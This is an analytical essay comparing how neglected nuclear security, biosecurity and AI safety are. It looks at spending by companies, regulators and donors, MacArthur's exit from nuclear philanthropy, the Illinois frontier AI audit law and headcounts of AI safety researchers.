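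DNA synthesis screening, which many suppliers do voluntarily, is a much clearer case of private spending on catastrophic risk. Comparing orders with known dangerous sequences is mostly automatic and cheap. The larger cost comes from paying trained staff to examine suspicious matches and from orders that arrive late or go to a competitor. If 50 companies each employed four reviewers at $150,000 each a year (all invented numbers), they would spend $30 million a year on reviewers, close to the $32 million in the 2023 tally for all company AI safety teams in 2022.

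Screening brings a company little revenue, so most of its cost should count as dedicated biosecurity spending. Federal biodefense totals don't include this cost because companies pay it. When screening is voluntary, companies that don't screen can charge less and deliver sooner than those that do. A legal requirement would remove that advantage.

### What reactor operators pay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires nuclear operators to prepare for well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. Perkins (2019), in *Security Investments Workshop*, a presentation by the industry's trade body, put the cost of security at all American plants at $1.147 billion in 2017. Operations accounted for $914 million of this, and equipment and construction for $232 million.

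The same presentation gives an average operating budget of about $14 million, apparently per plant, including $9.8 million for security staff and $2.7 million for training. For about 60 plants, that comes to roughly $840 million, close to the $914 million reported for the whole industry. An older estimate from the American Action Forum, a think tank, is only $4.4 million per plant, but it covers just the pay of guards that operators employ directly. The think tank cites a total of about 9,000 guards, many of them probably contractors.

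Operators also pay for upgrades that regulators demand. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), capital spending to meet regulations peaked at $2.52 billion in 2014 and fell to $341 million in 2023. Much of the spending at the peak was for changes made after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

The industry also pays most of the NRC's own costs. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an annual fee of $5.554 million for each of 95 reactors, or $528 million in all. The agency expects to collect another $159 million from power-reactor companies for specific services such as inspections and licence reviews.

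| What the American nuclear power industry pays for | Year | Total | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guards and other security | 2017 | $1,147 million | about $19 million per plant |
| Capital spending to meet regulations | 2023 | $341 million | about $6 million per plant |
| NRC fees | fiscal 2026 | $686 million | about $7 million per reactor |

The three rows add up to $2.2 billion, but the evidence only supports an estimate of roughly $2 billion. The rows come from different years, and the first two probably overlap because some security equipment is required by regulation.

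The fees that the nuclear industry pays to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are easy to count twice. They will recover $819 million of the agency's $972 million budget in 2026, so an analyst can count the budget or the fees, but not both in full. Not all of the fee money makes reactors safer, since one reason for the increase in 2026 is the cost of an office relocation.

### Accidents and theft, not war

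The guards and upgrades protect against the theft of nuclear material and the release of radiation through accident or sabotage. A large release could make a region uninhabitable for years, so preventing one is worth a lot of money. But nuclear war would start with weapons that governments control, and protecting power plants doesn't affect governments' decisions to launch them.

Guarding the fuel at ordinary American reactors against theft does less to prevent nuclear terrorism than guarding the more highly enriched fuel that some newer designs need. Ordinary reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, far too little for a bomb. Their used fuel contains plutonium, but the fuel is dangerously radioactive, and a thief would need a chemical plant to extract the plutonium.

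A count limited to nuclear war would therefore exclude nearly all of the $2 billion. A broader count of nuclear safety and security would include it, but would also have to include plants in other countries. The closest match in the earlier American figures is the $1.31 billion that NNSA requested for guarding its weapons laboratories and factories. Security at private plants cost $1.15 billion in 2017, before nearly a decade of inflation, so adding it would roughly double the total for American spending on protecting nuclear sites.

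AI has no equally close match. Estimated pay at four labs and Anthropic's safety compute together came to $0.9–1.8 billion a year, which looks similar to the $2 billion for reactors, but the AI figure is mainly for research and testing, while the nuclear figure is mainly for guards, equipment and fees. A comparable AI figure would also include what labs spend on protecting their data centres and making ordinary products reliable, which Anthropic's published share of compute for safety doesn't cover. If only spending on catastrophic risk counts, including company money makes AI safety look less neglected but barely changes how neglected nuclear security looks.

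### How a rule creates private spending

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to hire guards, and electricity customers or shareholders bear the cost. A government can create hundreds of millions of dollars of safety spending this way without any of it appearing in an appropriations bill. A count based only on public budgets will therefore make a regulated field look more neglected than it is.

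Even the regulator has difficulty estimating how a rule will affect spending. In its analysis of a reactor security rule from the late 2000s, the NRC expected a one-time cost of about $116 million for all plants, followed by about $39 million a year. According to Perkins, the industry's capital spending on security rose from $81 million in 2008 to $787 million in 2010, and totaled about $2.2 billion over the four years from 2009. Some of that may have been for earlier orders, which the NRC left out of its estimate, or for projects the rule didn't require. Even so, the difference is too large to use the official estimate in place of a record of what companies spent.

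Compulsory spending also complicates the test for AI labs' safety work, which is whether a company would spend about as much if nobody there worried about catastrophe. A reactor operator would, because the law requires it. For regulated industries, a better test is how much companies would spend without the rules. Reactor operators would probably spend less than NRC rules require, but they would still pay for some guards and safety equipment because a meltdown would destroy a plant worth billions.

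A June 2026 proposal gives a partial indication of how much the nuclear industry spends on plant security. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would loosen rules on plant security and drug testing, and estimates that this would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The yearly equivalent, which also includes a small saving for the agency, is $45–52 million. The rule would not reduce public spending on plant guards, because there is no public budget for them.

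NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would remove burdens "without compromising security" (NRC, 2026). In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that operators could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police, but it welcomes stricter protection for the more highly enriched fuel.

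The NRC's estimate suggests that the agency doesn't expect many operators to replace most of their guards. One guard post costs about $356,000 a year in Perkins, so $45–52 million would pay for only two or three posts at each plant. But critics worry about what the rule allows, and the agency's last estimate may have been far too low. If operators did replace most of their guards, the savings would be several times larger and the plants would depend on police officers who have other duties.

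The amount of spending is also a poor measure of whether the guards could stop an attack. The NRC tests this with mock attacks, which the law requires at least every three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that 11 of the 23 such inspections in 2012 found deficiencies. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed cutting the hours for direct security inspections, including the mock attacks, by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

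### The Illinois audits

Illinois has begun to apply the same mechanism to AI. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but they don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

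A reactor operator needs a licence before starting the reactor, and NRC staff keep inspecting the plant afterwards. An AI developer in Illinois can release a new model without prior permission, but must publish a report on its risk assessments before or at release. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an auditor then checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls. This is closer to auditing a company's accounts than to testing a reactor's defences with a mock attack. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the law includes rules on competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the results.

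The price of an audit is unknown, because no developer has had to buy one. As a rough illustration, at the NRC's hourly rate of $337, ten specialists working for a full year would cost about $5 million, slightly less than the annual fee for one reactor. This assumes 1,481 productive hours per person, the figure the agency uses for its own staff. If six developers qualified, the total would be $30 million a year. The size of the team and the number of developers are guesses. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the bill would also make large developers pay regulatory fees, which would add to the total.

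A developer that breaks the law can be fined at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so skipping a $5 million audit could be cheaper than paying for it. A large company would probably still comply, to avoid a public case against it. The NRC has a stronger threat because it can order a reactor to shut down. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million in sales for every day it is idle.

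Developers may also spend more on the safety measures themselves than on the auditor. Reactor operators pay more for security than for NRC fees because the rules specify what kind of attack they must be able to stop. The Illinois law requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so how much they must spend depends largely on what they promise. A developer could cut that cost by promising less, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

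## Philanthropy after MacArthur left the nuclear field

Donors supply a small part of the money in all three fields, but many claims about neglectedness are based only on their grants. In nuclear security, a handful of foundations provide most of the philanthropic funding, so one foundation's decision can change the philanthropic total. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest of these funders, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants ending in 2023.

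### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a $100 million "Big Bet" from 2015 to 2020, which built on $460 million of funding over three decades. The time-limited programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles. *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, a statement by the Arms Control Association, one of the grantees, gives a slightly higher total of $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014.

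An outside firm, ORS Impact, evaluated the programme in 2020. It found that grantees had produced credible policy proposals, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped keep talks between governments open. But it saw no "line-of-sight" to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or to a negotiated deal on weapons material by 2030. MacArthur therefore said it was leaving because of low tractability, and did not claim that the field had enough money.

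The Arms Control Association found it puzzling that MacArthur's board didn't choose more achievable goals and stay. The association had a financial stake, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. Its objection is still reasonable, because failing to eliminate the world's stockpiles of bomb material in ten years is weak evidence against pursuing more modest goals, such as keeping talks open.

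MacArthur spent about $30 million on its final grants. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the largest share when the article was written, $9.2 million, went to six partnerships that run dialogues on nuclear issues. Other grants paid for research that challenges deterrence theory, work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power, and efforts to bring a wider range of people into the field. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* lists the last 14 grants, which were in addition to 28 earlier ones.

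In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma estimated the funding gap MacArthur's exit would leave. Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, but wrote in a personal capacity. MacArthur gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, roughly a third of the $47 million from all donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to start giving around $10 million a year, so Toma put the shortfall after 2023 at only $5 million.

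She expected more damage than that figure implies, including a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Several organisations had few other large funders, and MacArthur's grants were large, flexible and multi-year. A new funder with the same budget might support entirely different groups.

Donors had been leaving for decades before MacArthur did. The number of American foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994, according to a count cited in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025). Many of the organisations that lost grants turned to governments instead, but government funding later shrank too.

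### Checking the nuclear total

The $47 million comes from a database run by the funders group and Candid, which collects data on grants. A forecasting question written in 2022, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the database's totals for six years:

| Year | Nuclear grants, in $ million |
|---|---:|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
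| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

The online figure for 2017 is 50% higher than the printed one. The printed edition for that year, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019), lists 203 nuclear grants worth $48.1 million, out of $435.4 million for peace and security as a whole. The index combines public data on the largest American foundations with whatever other funders choose to submit, according to its first edition (Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group), so late reporting could explain the difference.

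The series is also hard to reconcile with the average of $47 million. If both are right, donors gave only about $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015. Using the printed value for 2017 raises that to $34 million a year, which is more plausible but still a guess. The average is probably good enough to show the scale of the field, but the yearly figures are too unreliable to show a trend.

If the yearly figures are roughly right, most of the fall came before MacArthur left. The total fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, while the foundation was still making grants. Some of that fall may be an artefact of multi-year grants, and funders may not have reported all their 2021 grants by the time the question appeared.

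MacArthur accounted for nearly 60% of nuclear grants in 2021, according to *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, a 2022 opinion article by Toma and a colleague in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That would leave about $11 million from everyone else. The article also puts nuclear work at less than 1% of peace and security grants that year. Its share in the printed index for 2017 was 11%, so the database may also have changed its scope.

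The newest estimate of total nuclear philanthropy is an informal guess of "perhaps only ~$30m" in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, which summarizes more than 25 conversations with people in the field in early 2024. This matches the low end of 80,000 Hours' $30–35 million, but the two may share a source. There appears to be no public measured total for any year after MacArthur's exit. It is also unclear whether $30 million is a historic low, because GiveWell's older investigation, *Nuclear security*, put grants from major American foundations at about the same amount, before adjusting for inflation.

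Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, describes itself as the largest remaining donor. It has given more than $160 million over four decades, an average of about $4 million a year. In April 2025 it started a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge and the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens, with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and the members might have spent some of it on nuclear work anyway.

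### AI safety donors in 2025 and 2026

Donors to AI safety have meanwhile increased their giving quickly. According to a digest that a forum writer compiled in mid-2026, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder "by far". It made 184 grants from its main AI fund in 2025, and the writer expects its AI giving to more than double in 2026.

Longview directed over $60 million to AI risk in 2025, more than twice its 2024 amount. The running total on its website rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That increase is more than MacArthur's whole Big Bet, and more than Carnegie has given to nuclear security in forty years. But it may include older gifts that Longview had not counted before, because if Longview moved $60 million in 2025 and somewhat under $30 million in 2024, hardly any of the $89 million is left for the six years before.

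The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025. One analysis sorted the 89 recipients by subject and attributed about $29 million to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $161,000 to all other catastrophic risks combined. The person who did the sorting recalled that the fund used to give more to other work, including reducing the risk of nuclear war. Some of the money for AI therefore probably displaced grants to the other fields.

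| AI safety donor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving (lower bound) | $60 million | $120 million |
| Longview | over $60 million | $177 million by June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $20–40 million planned, all causes |
| Macroscopic | under $33 million, all causes | up to $100 million, all causes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $6 million in a typical year | uncertain |

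The Coefficient row is based only on the assumptions that the largest donor gave at least as much as Longview in 2025 and then doubled its giving. The true amounts are probably much higher. Even with these low figures, the first three rows total about $150 million for 2025 and more than $300 million for 2026.

The table leaves out several newer or smaller funders. Lightcone Commons planned to give around $20 million in its first round, but part of its money comes from donors already represented in other rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million over three years, and Schmidt Sciences ran a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. Adding all of these in full would count some grants twice.

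#### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. By the middle of the year it had announced $130 million in grants, which may take years to reach the recipients.

Only part of the $130 million can be for AI safety. The foundation also supports life sciences, communities and work on AI's economic effects. Its fourth area, "AI resilience", covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. If the foundation divided its money equally among the four areas, and then among the four parts of AI resilience, model safety would get about $8 million of the grants announced so far and $63 million of the full billion. This equal split is hypothetical, but it is much more plausible than assuming that the whole billion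 will go to AI safety.

### Biosecurity donors

The most detailed attempt to add up biosecurity philanthropy is a forum study done for Open Philanthropy in about 40 hours. The author searched for foundations that fund work on disease outbreaks and made a low and a high estimate for each. The estimates added up to between $780 million and $1.6 billion a year, and after a rough cross-check the author settled on an estimate of $1 billion.

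Most of this comes from four funders: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). CEPI gets some of its money from the Gates Foundation, and the study's low estimate accounts for this overlap.

Readers found that the study's comparison with government spending had treated the White House's five-year, $88.2 billion request for pandemic preparedness as a single year's budget. This put the American share of the world's government spending on biosecurity at about 90%, based on a rough total of $100 billion. The share falls to about a quarter using $23 billion, an estimate of actual American spending in 2023. The author accepted the correction.

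The mistake did not affect the $1 billion for donors, which came from the foundations' own reports, but it could have misled donors by making biosecurity outside America look almost unfunded. The $100 billion for governments is also weak, because it rests on the assumption that governments devote about 1% of their public health budgets to biosecurity. The author thought the result could easily be twice too high. It makes up most of the study's $130 billion total, the same figure that 80,000 Hours cites for outbreak prevention worldwide.

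Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet gave each of a funder's subjects the funder's full weight instead of dividing it among them. This distorted the breakdown by subject, which the author also revised.

Very little of the $1 billion is specifically for the worst pandemics. The study lists Open Philanthropy at $30 million, Effective Giving at $10 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge at under $3 million together. These four donors, all in or near effective altruism, gave about $43 million, or 4% of the $1 billion. The author thought, without much confidence, that such donors provide over 80% of philanthropy for catastrophic biological risks, which would put all such philanthropy at no more than about $53 million. That is close to the $47 million for nuclear security before MacArthur left. The $53 million excludes general work on vaccines and surveillance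 that would also help in a catastrophe, so it understates how much donors contribute.

### Does a shortage of donors make a dollar more valuable?

The analyst who put AI safety spending at $114 million doubted that MacArthur's exit had made nuclear grants much more valuable. If donors give $47 million and the whole field receives $4.04 billion, losing every donor would cut total funding by 1.16%. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of the next dollar would rise by about the same percentage. Losing only MacArthur's $15 million would raise it by less than 0.5%.

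The effect looks far larger when only philanthropy is counted. A fall from $47 million to $30 million would make the next dollar 57% more valuable. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, the guide that supplied the analyst's $47 million figure, opens its summary with the decline in donor funding and notes that the decline coincided with new nuclear challenges.

The analyst's calculation is right if government and donor money are interchangeable, and it doesn't depend much on the government total. Using 80,000 Hours' current figure of $1 billion instead of $4.04 billion, losing $47 million would still be a cut of under 5%. The disagreement is over whether governments would pay for the same work.

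Toma's answer is that governments pursue narrow national interests and need an independent check. Her article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists work that donors paid for:

- In 2010 Ploughshares Fund and other donors brought nuclear groups together behind a campaign for the Senate to ratify New START, which cut deployed American and Russian strategic warheads by roughly 30%.
- During the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, foundations paid for unofficial meetings between experts, including dinners in Geneva.
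- A Carnegie grant supported Princeton researchers who suggested how to redesign the core of Iran's Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade material.

NTI (2026), the annual report of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds a more recent case, a coalition in Nevada against renewed nuclear testing.

The Nevada coalition and the New START campaign are the best examples for Toma's side, because a government is unlikely to pay for either. Unofficial talks are useful because the participants don't speak for their governments, though a foreign ministry can discreetly pay for them. The Arak research is the weakest example, because governments employ many reactor physicists. Princeton may have had the idea first, but that doesn't show that only a donor would have funded it.

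None of the examples shows how much the grants changed the outcome. New START might have passed without the campaign. Persbo and Seyle quote Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice-president at MacArthur, who said in 2001 that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War.

Donors also fund less political work than the argument suggests. Toma knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that lobbied or made political donations, and of only one time in 15 years that nuclear experts had hired a public relations firm. Foundations avoid funding lobbying and political donations partly because their own donors want tax deductions, which such spending doesn't earn. If independent pressure on governments is the main reason to count donors separately, the relevant budget is much smaller than $30 million.

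A simple model shows what the two sides need to believe. Suppose the field consists of work that governments fund and work that only donors will fund, each with logarithmic returns. Doubling spending on the donor-only work would achieve some fraction of the benefit of doubling spending on everything. If that fraction is larger than the donor-only share of total spending, the next dollar does more good in the donor-only work than in the government-funded work.

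With $30 million from donors in a field of about $1 billion, the fraction has to exceed only 3%, or 1.2% with the analyst's figures. Someone who gives donor campaigns even modest credit for New START will think they pass this threshold, but someone who thinks the Senate would have ratified the treaty anyway and that the dinners in Geneva made no difference may not.

The cut averages around 1% across the field, but some organisations face much larger losses. The Arms Control Association stood to lose a quarter of its income, which a bigger budget for guarding warheads would not replace. MacArthur's exit could therefore leave the field's total funding almost unchanged while forcing some of the few groups that criticize nuclear policy to close.

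Applications to the new joint fund are some evidence of unmet demand. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports nearly 500 applications in the first round and more than $68 million in promising proposals. The fund's members gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation, or about 8% of the $68 million. The remaining $63 million is twice what all donors together are thought to give the field in a year.

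This evidence has the same weakness as ASPR's list of medical countermeasures, because applicants will always ask for more than a funder has. However, reviewers had already judged these proposals promising, so the sum is more informative than a list of everything applicants wanted. It suggests that nuclear security could absorb more money, but does not show that the unfunded projects would do as much good as grants in AI safety or biosecurity.

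Large donors had other reasons not to step in. One commenter on the 2024 summary asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double nuclear philanthropy, which it could easily afford to do. The summary's author leaned towards thinking AI safety and catastrophic biological risks were still more pressing, and added that small grants in an unfamiliar field take staff time that could go to bigger grants elsewhere. The author thought medium-sized donors might be a better fit. If that is right, the field lacks donors partly because large funders use their staff's time elsewhere, not because they examined the projects and found them poor.

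### What a donor-only comparison leaves out

On donor money alone, nuclear security is more neglected than AI safety. AI safety received at least five times as much in 2025 ($150 million against about $30 million) and at least ten times as much in 2026, if nuclear giving has stayed level. Funding for biosecurity work on catastrophic risks, at roughly $43–53 million, is much closer to the nuclear total. The $1 billion total for biosecurity, broadly defined, is larger than that of either other field.

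Counting only donations also understates AI safety funding. It leaves out an estimated $0.9–1.8 billion a year for safety staff at four labs and safety compute at Anthropic, as well as $120 million in dedicated public budgets. When these are included, the $150 million from donors is only about 7–13% of the total.

The omission is even larger for nuclear security. Adding just the $2.39 billion that NNSA requested for nonproliferation and counterterrorism brings the total to $2.42 billion, of which donors supply about 1%. On these wider totals, nuclear security has 1.2 to 2.1 times as much money as AI safety, so AI safety becomes the more neglected field. This comparison mixes years and includes only one country's nuclear programmes. It also leaves out nuclear-armed states' spending on their arsenals, which Defense Daily's *U.S., Other Powers Increased Spending On Nuclear Weapons In 2025* (2026)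 puts at $118.8 billion in 2025.

The case for counting donors separately also applies to AI, because labs are unlikely to pay for campaigns to delay their own models. An analyst comparing funding for independent criticism should therefore exclude spending on lab safety teams as well as NNSA spending, and nuclear security may well be the more neglected field by that narrower measure.

For the same reason, grants from the OpenAI Foundation are a poor substitute for grants from other donors. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so a group campaigning for strict limits on the company would be asking one of the company's largest shareholders for money. The foundation might still fund such a group, but a count of independent donors should list its grants separately.

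## Counting people instead of money

A headcount avoids one problem with spending totals, because someone who works on AI safety counts as one person whether a donor, a government or a company pays the salary. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best-known count of the field, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on AI safety, up from about 400 in his 2022 count. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time workers.

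### How the census works

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety. He based each estimate, which he calls "an intuitive guess", on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). His non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. More than half of the active technical groups have five people or fewer, so missing one of them affects the total much less than a wrong guess for a large organisation.

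Part of the increase since 2022 comes from counting more organisations. The technical groups that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs in the new data, compared with about 300 in the old count. From 386, technical staff grew by 56% in three years instead of doubling. But 386 is probably too high for 2022, because McAleese assumed that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. For example, his data gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers for every year since 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had 30 people at most, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

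Another reader noticed that the new data raised the estimates for all the earlier years. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing some now, and the true number could be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900–1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. Only the added organisations suggest that the present count is too low, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem.

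The 2022 count also included about 80 independent researchers, students and others outside the main organisations. The new count has no such category, although it lists a few individuals by name.

### Who is missing

The census probably misses the most people at the frontier labs. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, numbers that McAleese based partly on the labs' published research. The non-technical list adds ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind, and nobody for Anthropic. The total for the three companies is 105, while Olson estimated 373 for the same three plus xAI. Using her figure instead would raise the census to about 1,370, and using the high case of 1,100 lab staff would raise it to about 2,100.

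Universities are harder to count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do the same work under another name, and some split their time between safety and other research. The researcher put the center's technical staff at 18, where McAleese had ten, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had counted only people at self-described safety organisations and said he was using those organisations as a proxy for the field.

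An earlier estimate shows how much counting academics could change the total. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) combined three methods. A database of organisations gave an average of 196 technical FTEs, McAleese's 2022 figures, slightly adapted, gave 267, and the method that counted a share of academic computer science gave 580. The combined estimate was 400 people, including those in governance and strategy, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. McAleese's total was also 400, but this is not independent confirmation because Hilton used McAleese's figures in one of the three methods.

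Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as operations, though the interval ran from 2 to 2,357. Including them, the field had about 1,200 people in early 2023, more than McAleese counted in 2025. The definitions differ, because McAleese includes some organisations that mainly train or support researchers. Even so, whether support staff are counted can change the total more than growth between 2023 and 2025 did.

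Some errors instead make the total too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that also studies ethics and the humanities. Someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them, or about six, did work relevant to the most advanced AI. Removing the other 19, and making the same proportional cut to the 15 people at the Ada Lovelace Institute, would lower the total by only 30. The count probably omits many more people than that.

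### The estimate of a few thousand

Nobody appears to have published a full update of the census in 2026. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) repeats 80,000 Hours' guess of "a few thousand people" but doesn't explain how the organisation reached it. Qureshi also says 1,100 may be an undercount, for the same reason as the Berkeley researcher. 80,000 Hours adds that not all of these few thousand people focus on AI systems that might seek power, so part of the difference between the two estimates comes from including more kinds of AI risk.

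The higher figure is still plausible because there are research fellows to count as well as the missing lab staff and academics. According to a review of hiring in the field in spring 2026, 2,000–2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year. Assuming each fellowship lasts three months, they add 500–625 FTEs, about half the census total. Whether trainees should count fully is debatable. Hilton left out people still learning the skills they needed, but many fellows already do research.

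Qureshi argues that even a few thousand people working on AI safety is very few, because the Nature Conservancy has 3,000–4,000 employees and the World Health Organization (WHO) more than 8,000. But those figures include everyone at a large organisation, while the AI safety figure includes only specialists in one risk. Most WHO employees don't work on the worst pandemics, and neither organisation works on nuclear war. The comparisons show that AI safety has few people compared with conservation or public health, but not how its numbers compare with those in nuclear security and biosecurity.

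McAleese also tried to estimate how many people the problem needs. He compared AI safety with technical projects such as the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000), using rough figures from ChatGPT. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. If 80,000 Hours is right, the field already has that many. But those projects had fairly clear goals, and nobody knows whether controlling very capable AI is as manageable. One reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

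### Headcounts in nuclear security and biosecurity

Official headcounts can be misleading, as NNSA's is. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's 2027 request would pay for 1,992 full-time federal staff. That is less than twice the number of people in McAleese's census, and perhaps fewer than the "few thousand" in AI safety. Yet the request totals $32.80 billion, or $16.5 million for each federal employee.

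NNSA's federal staff mostly oversee contractors. Companies and universities run the agency's laboratories and factories under contract and employ more than 50,000 people there, at least 25 for every federal employee. Including these workers raises NNSA's headcount from under twice the number of people in the AI safety census to almost 50 times that number. Most of them make or maintain weapons, so they belong in a nuclear security total only if weapons spending is also included.

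Federal staff numbers also don't always track the amount of work. The House appropriations bill would keep NNSA's account for federal salaries and expenses at its 2026 level of $525 million, while giving weapons programmes 8% more than their regular 2026 funding. An analyst counting federal employees would see little or no growth.

Counting the IAEA's safeguards inspectors comes much closer to counting dedicated staff. There are roughly 300 of them, less than a third of the number of people in McAleese's census. By that comparison, nuclear security looks like the more neglected field, but the count excludes the analysts, laboratory staff and people who maintain cameras and seals, all of whom inspectors rely on. It also excludes the diplomats, officers and officials who do most of the work of preventing war between nuclear powers, alongside many other duties.

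Staff at private arms-control groups are a better match for staff at AI safety nonprofits, but no one seems to have counted them in a comparable way. If each costs $175,000, the $30 million that donors give to the nuclear field would pay for about 170 people. That gives a sense of scale, but it can't test the ranking by money, because it is only the donor total divided by an assumed cost per person.

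Biosecurity also seems to lack a census, and it would be the hardest of the three fields to count. A few people study engineered pandemics full time. Many others, including epidemiologists, nurses and laboratory technicians, spend most years on ordinary disease but would work almost entirely on a severe outbreak if one occurred. A count of specialists would leave out most of the people who would respond, but including everyone who might help would mean counting much of the health system. Counting full-time equivalents only partly solves this, because an epidemiologist who spends 5% of a normal year on preparedness counts as 0.05, however useful they would be in an emergency.

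### Dollars per person

Dividing money by people shows what each measure leaves out. The AI safety groups in the table are the ones in McAleese's census, excluding labs and government bodies. The row for ASPR, the American health preparedness agency, is based on the assumption that its operations budget, excluding hospital grants, pays for staff at $250,000 each.

| Group | Money per year | People | Money per person |
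|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI safety groups outside labs and governments | $150 million from donors | about 860 | $0.17 million |
| Anthropic's safety work, with compute | $0.8–1.4 billion | 119 | $7–12 million |
| IAEA safeguards | about $165 million | about 300 inspectors | $0.6 million |
| NNSA, federal staff only | $32.8 billion | 1,992 | $16.5 million |
| NNSA, with contractors | $32.8 billion | at least 52,000 | at most $0.6 million |
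| ASPR | $3.69 billion | about 1,000 | $3.7 million |

All of these figures are rough. The $150 million is a lower bound, and some of the groups also have money from universities or investors. The budgets and headcounts come from different years, and Anthropic disputes the figure of 119.

Even so, an extra $1 million would employ almost six people at the AI safety groups, but at Anthropic, once compute is included, it would pay for the work of at most one-seventh of a person. At ASPR it might buy medicines without adding any staff. Spending per person also doesn't measure quality.

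### When each measure is better

Headcount is a better measure than funding when money can't quickly buy the expertise a field needs, as appears to be the case in AI safety. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some leave places unfilled. According to the 2026 hiring review, organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for people who can already work alone. Another $50 million might therefore raise salaries or sit unspent before it produced much more research.

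Donors are also short of staff, although this part of the field would look well supplied if measured in dollars. A grantmaker estimated in 2026 that only 30–60 people worldwide worked on AI safety grants. If they handle at least $300 million this year, each is responsible for $5–10 million or more. Some grantmakers say they pass up promising projects because they lack time to examine them.

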